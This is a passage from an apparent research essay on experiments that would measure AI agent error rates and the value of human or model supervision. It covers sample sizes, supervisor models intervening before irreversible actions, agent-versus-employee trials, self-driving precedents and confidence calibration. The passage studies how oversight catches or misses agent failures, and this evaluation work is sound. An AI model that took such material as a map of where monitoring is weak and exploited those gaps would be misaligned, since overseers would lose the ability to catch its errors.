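1. As each task arrives, a computer assigns it to no human review, review of the finished work before it takes effect, or approval of each consequential action. Automatic tests run in all three groups. The company leaves out tasks where a mistake could be ruinous.
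2. The agent works without knowing the group, and employees can't move tasks between groups.
3. After two months, say, auditors who don't know the group check a random sample from each. Without this step, the unreviewed group would look better than it is, since nobody was looking for its errors.
4. The researchers compare total costs: losses from errors, review time, delays, and good work that reviewers wrongly changed.

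The second step matters because developers in METR's later productivity trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The fourth step matters because review can look thorough but still miss errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people ran tests and inspected the output without producing the evidence that would have exposed the hidden error. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls for much the same comparison in software engineering. It would compare the speed, cost and assurance of human-driven, fully automated and selectively supervised work.

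If the two groups have error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 7.85 comes from allowing a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The trial needs about 4,700 tasks per group to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The next table shows how the number of tasks depends on the agent and the reviewer.

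| Error rate without review | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Tasks per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 39% | 4,100 |
| 0.2% | 70% | 10,400 |

A trial that is too small may produce no errors to study. In one of Lijo's experiments with AI reviewers, all 120 drafts were correct, so he couldn't test his hypothesis about which drafts people would choose to share. By the 3/n rule, that result is still compatible with an error rate of 2.5%.

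Even a study with 4,700 tasks per group could compare only ordinary losses, because it would probably include no disasters. At a 1% error rate, each group would have about 47 errors. If one error in a thousand is a disaster, each group would have about a 5% chance of including a disaster.

The closest existing study is *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which built a simulated back office for an online shop. A supervising model watches an agent and sees each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happens. It may replace one action per run. The simulation can restore any earlier moment of a run, so the researchers then let the agent finish five times with the new action and five times with the original one. The difference between the two sets of results is the effect of the intervention. This method is better than random assignment, but the simulation makes the study less realistic.

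When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step without correcting anything, the agent succeeded 28% of the time. Without this comparison with the original action, they would have credited the supervisor with those successes.

Each interruption also carries a penalty of five percentage points. After this penalty, the best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate by 29 points, and it interrupted only 2 of 25 runs that were going well. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterward but the weakest at preventing them, so a company shouldn't choose a supervisor by how well it explains failures.

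These benefits wouldn't carry over to routine work. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure, because the researchers selected them that way. If only 2% of runs were going to fail and the supervisors behaved the same, Gemini's benefit would shrink from 29 points to about 1. GPT-6 Luna, which interrupted 8 of the 25 good runs, would do slightly more harm than good. The agents were also deliberately small models, and no humans supervised them. The same experiment is still needed with frontier agents, human supervisors and a natural failure rate.

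### People and agents on the same tasks

To find out whether an agent is worse than the employee it would replace, researchers could do the following:

1. Draw tasks from the audit's random sample, so that nobody has picked them for being hard for models or for people.
2. Give them to employees who already do this work, at their normal pace and with their usual tools. Give the agent the same files, permissions and background information.
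3. Have graders judge the results without knowing who produced them, and let both sides' results go through the same appeals.
4. Count errors, their costs and the time taken, and keep unfinished attempts in the count.

An employer may only need to know that the agent is not much worse than a person. If both err on 1% of tasks, a study needs about 4,900 tasks per group to rule out that the agent's error rate is more than half a percentage point higher. At two minutes per task, the human group would need around 160 hours.

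The study of professionals by Barres and colleagues comes closest to this design, but it lacks the random sample and the employees who already know the job. The researchers also replaced four workdays that had closed for inactivity, which a count of every attempt would have included.

Self-driving cars are the best precedent. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no higher than that, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock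 concluded that test drives alone couldn't establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). The RAND calculation was right, but Waymo got an answer sooner because injuries are far more common than deaths and the difference was far larger than 20%. After only 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Studies of agents could also detect a large difference with relatively few tasks, since about 1,100 per group are enough to tell a rate of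 1% from one of 0.1%.

Much of the work went into making the comparison fair. Waymo uses human crash data from the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), corrected for companies reporting scrapes that a person would never mention to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in its data from several companies were serious enough for a person to have reported them. After this correction, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than people over about 50 million miles. Comparisons between agents and office workers have the same bias, because an agent's log records every slip but nobody records the invoices an employee misfiles.

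IIHS could calculate this rate only for Waymo. Other companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody outside them knows how often their cars crash per mile. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. This variation between cities is a reason to publish results for agents by type of task.

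The convincing evidence about Waymo's driverless cars came after the company had put them on public roads. Convincing evidence about agents may likewise have to come from unsupervised use, which is a good reason to start with tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

### Whether confidence picks out the bad runs

If an agent could tell which of its runs had gone wrong, people could review those and skip the rest. To test this:

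1. The agent gives a probability of success before it starts, and again just before any action it can't undo.
2. Auditors check every run in the sample, however confident the agent was.
3. The researchers rank the runs by confidence and count how many of the failures fall among the least confident 5%, 10% and 20%.
4. They compare this with reviewing the same number of runs at random, and with a simple rule such as reviewing all refunds above $200.
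5. They repeat the comparison among runs of the same task.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed. If the least confident 10% of runs contain about 80% of the failures, estimating that share to within 8 percentage points requires 96 failures, or 9,600 tasks at a 1% failure rate. Showing that unreviewed runs fail less than 0.1% of the time requires another 3,000 runs from that group, all without a failure.

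An agent's confidence can be accurate on average without helping anyone choose which runs to review. An agent that is 99% sure of every refund and right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the refunds it gets wrong. An agent that is always 13 points too confident may still rank its runs correctly.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success on technical computer tasks, then ran each task 32 times. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its chance of success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, a small model predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 times. The tasks were demanding, and the study doesn't report how many failures a reviewer would catch by using the predictions to decide what to check.

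Comparing attempts at the same task is likely to be the hardest part. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained small agents to state their confidence more accurately. The agents got better at recognizing which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. This does almost nothing for the owner of the erratic agent. It helps the owner of the patchy agent, who could have learned the same thing from a list of past failures.

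Two other studies come closer to actual review. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) simulates limited review capacity, directed to the steps with the lowest confidence, but it assumes a reviewer who corrects every error. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that prepares quotes and passes doubtful cases to a slower model and finally to a person, using thresholds chosen for a target error rate. A full test would combine such thresholds with real reviewers, who miss some errors, and count the errors that remain.

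### Starting again with each new model

A shop with 50 refund cases a day needs two months to collect 3,000. If it switches to a new model during that time, it has to start the count again, because the error-free runs came from the old one. Upgrades in de la Gueronniere's data broke up to 2% of previously reliable tasks, so a 0.1% bound on the old model's error rate is weak evidence about the new model's, even if the new model is better on average. New instructions, tools or permissions can have the same effect.

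Waymo also changes its software, so its 271.3 million miles cover many versions. The company approves each release through a separate safety process and uses the crash record to check whether that process works. An AI company could do the same. If its last ten releases were all about as reliable as its tests predicted, a customer would have some reason to trust the prediction for the eleventh.

The shop could restart the count faster by keeping the audited tasks and giving them to the new model. Li and colleagues describe work by Williams and others that tests new models this way, on past user interactions. With 3,000 saved refund cases whose correct results are known, the shop could have a first answer within a day. But customers' requests change over time, and a saved conversation can't show how the customer would have replied to something the old model never wrote, so the shop would still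 need to audit a fresh sample of live cases.
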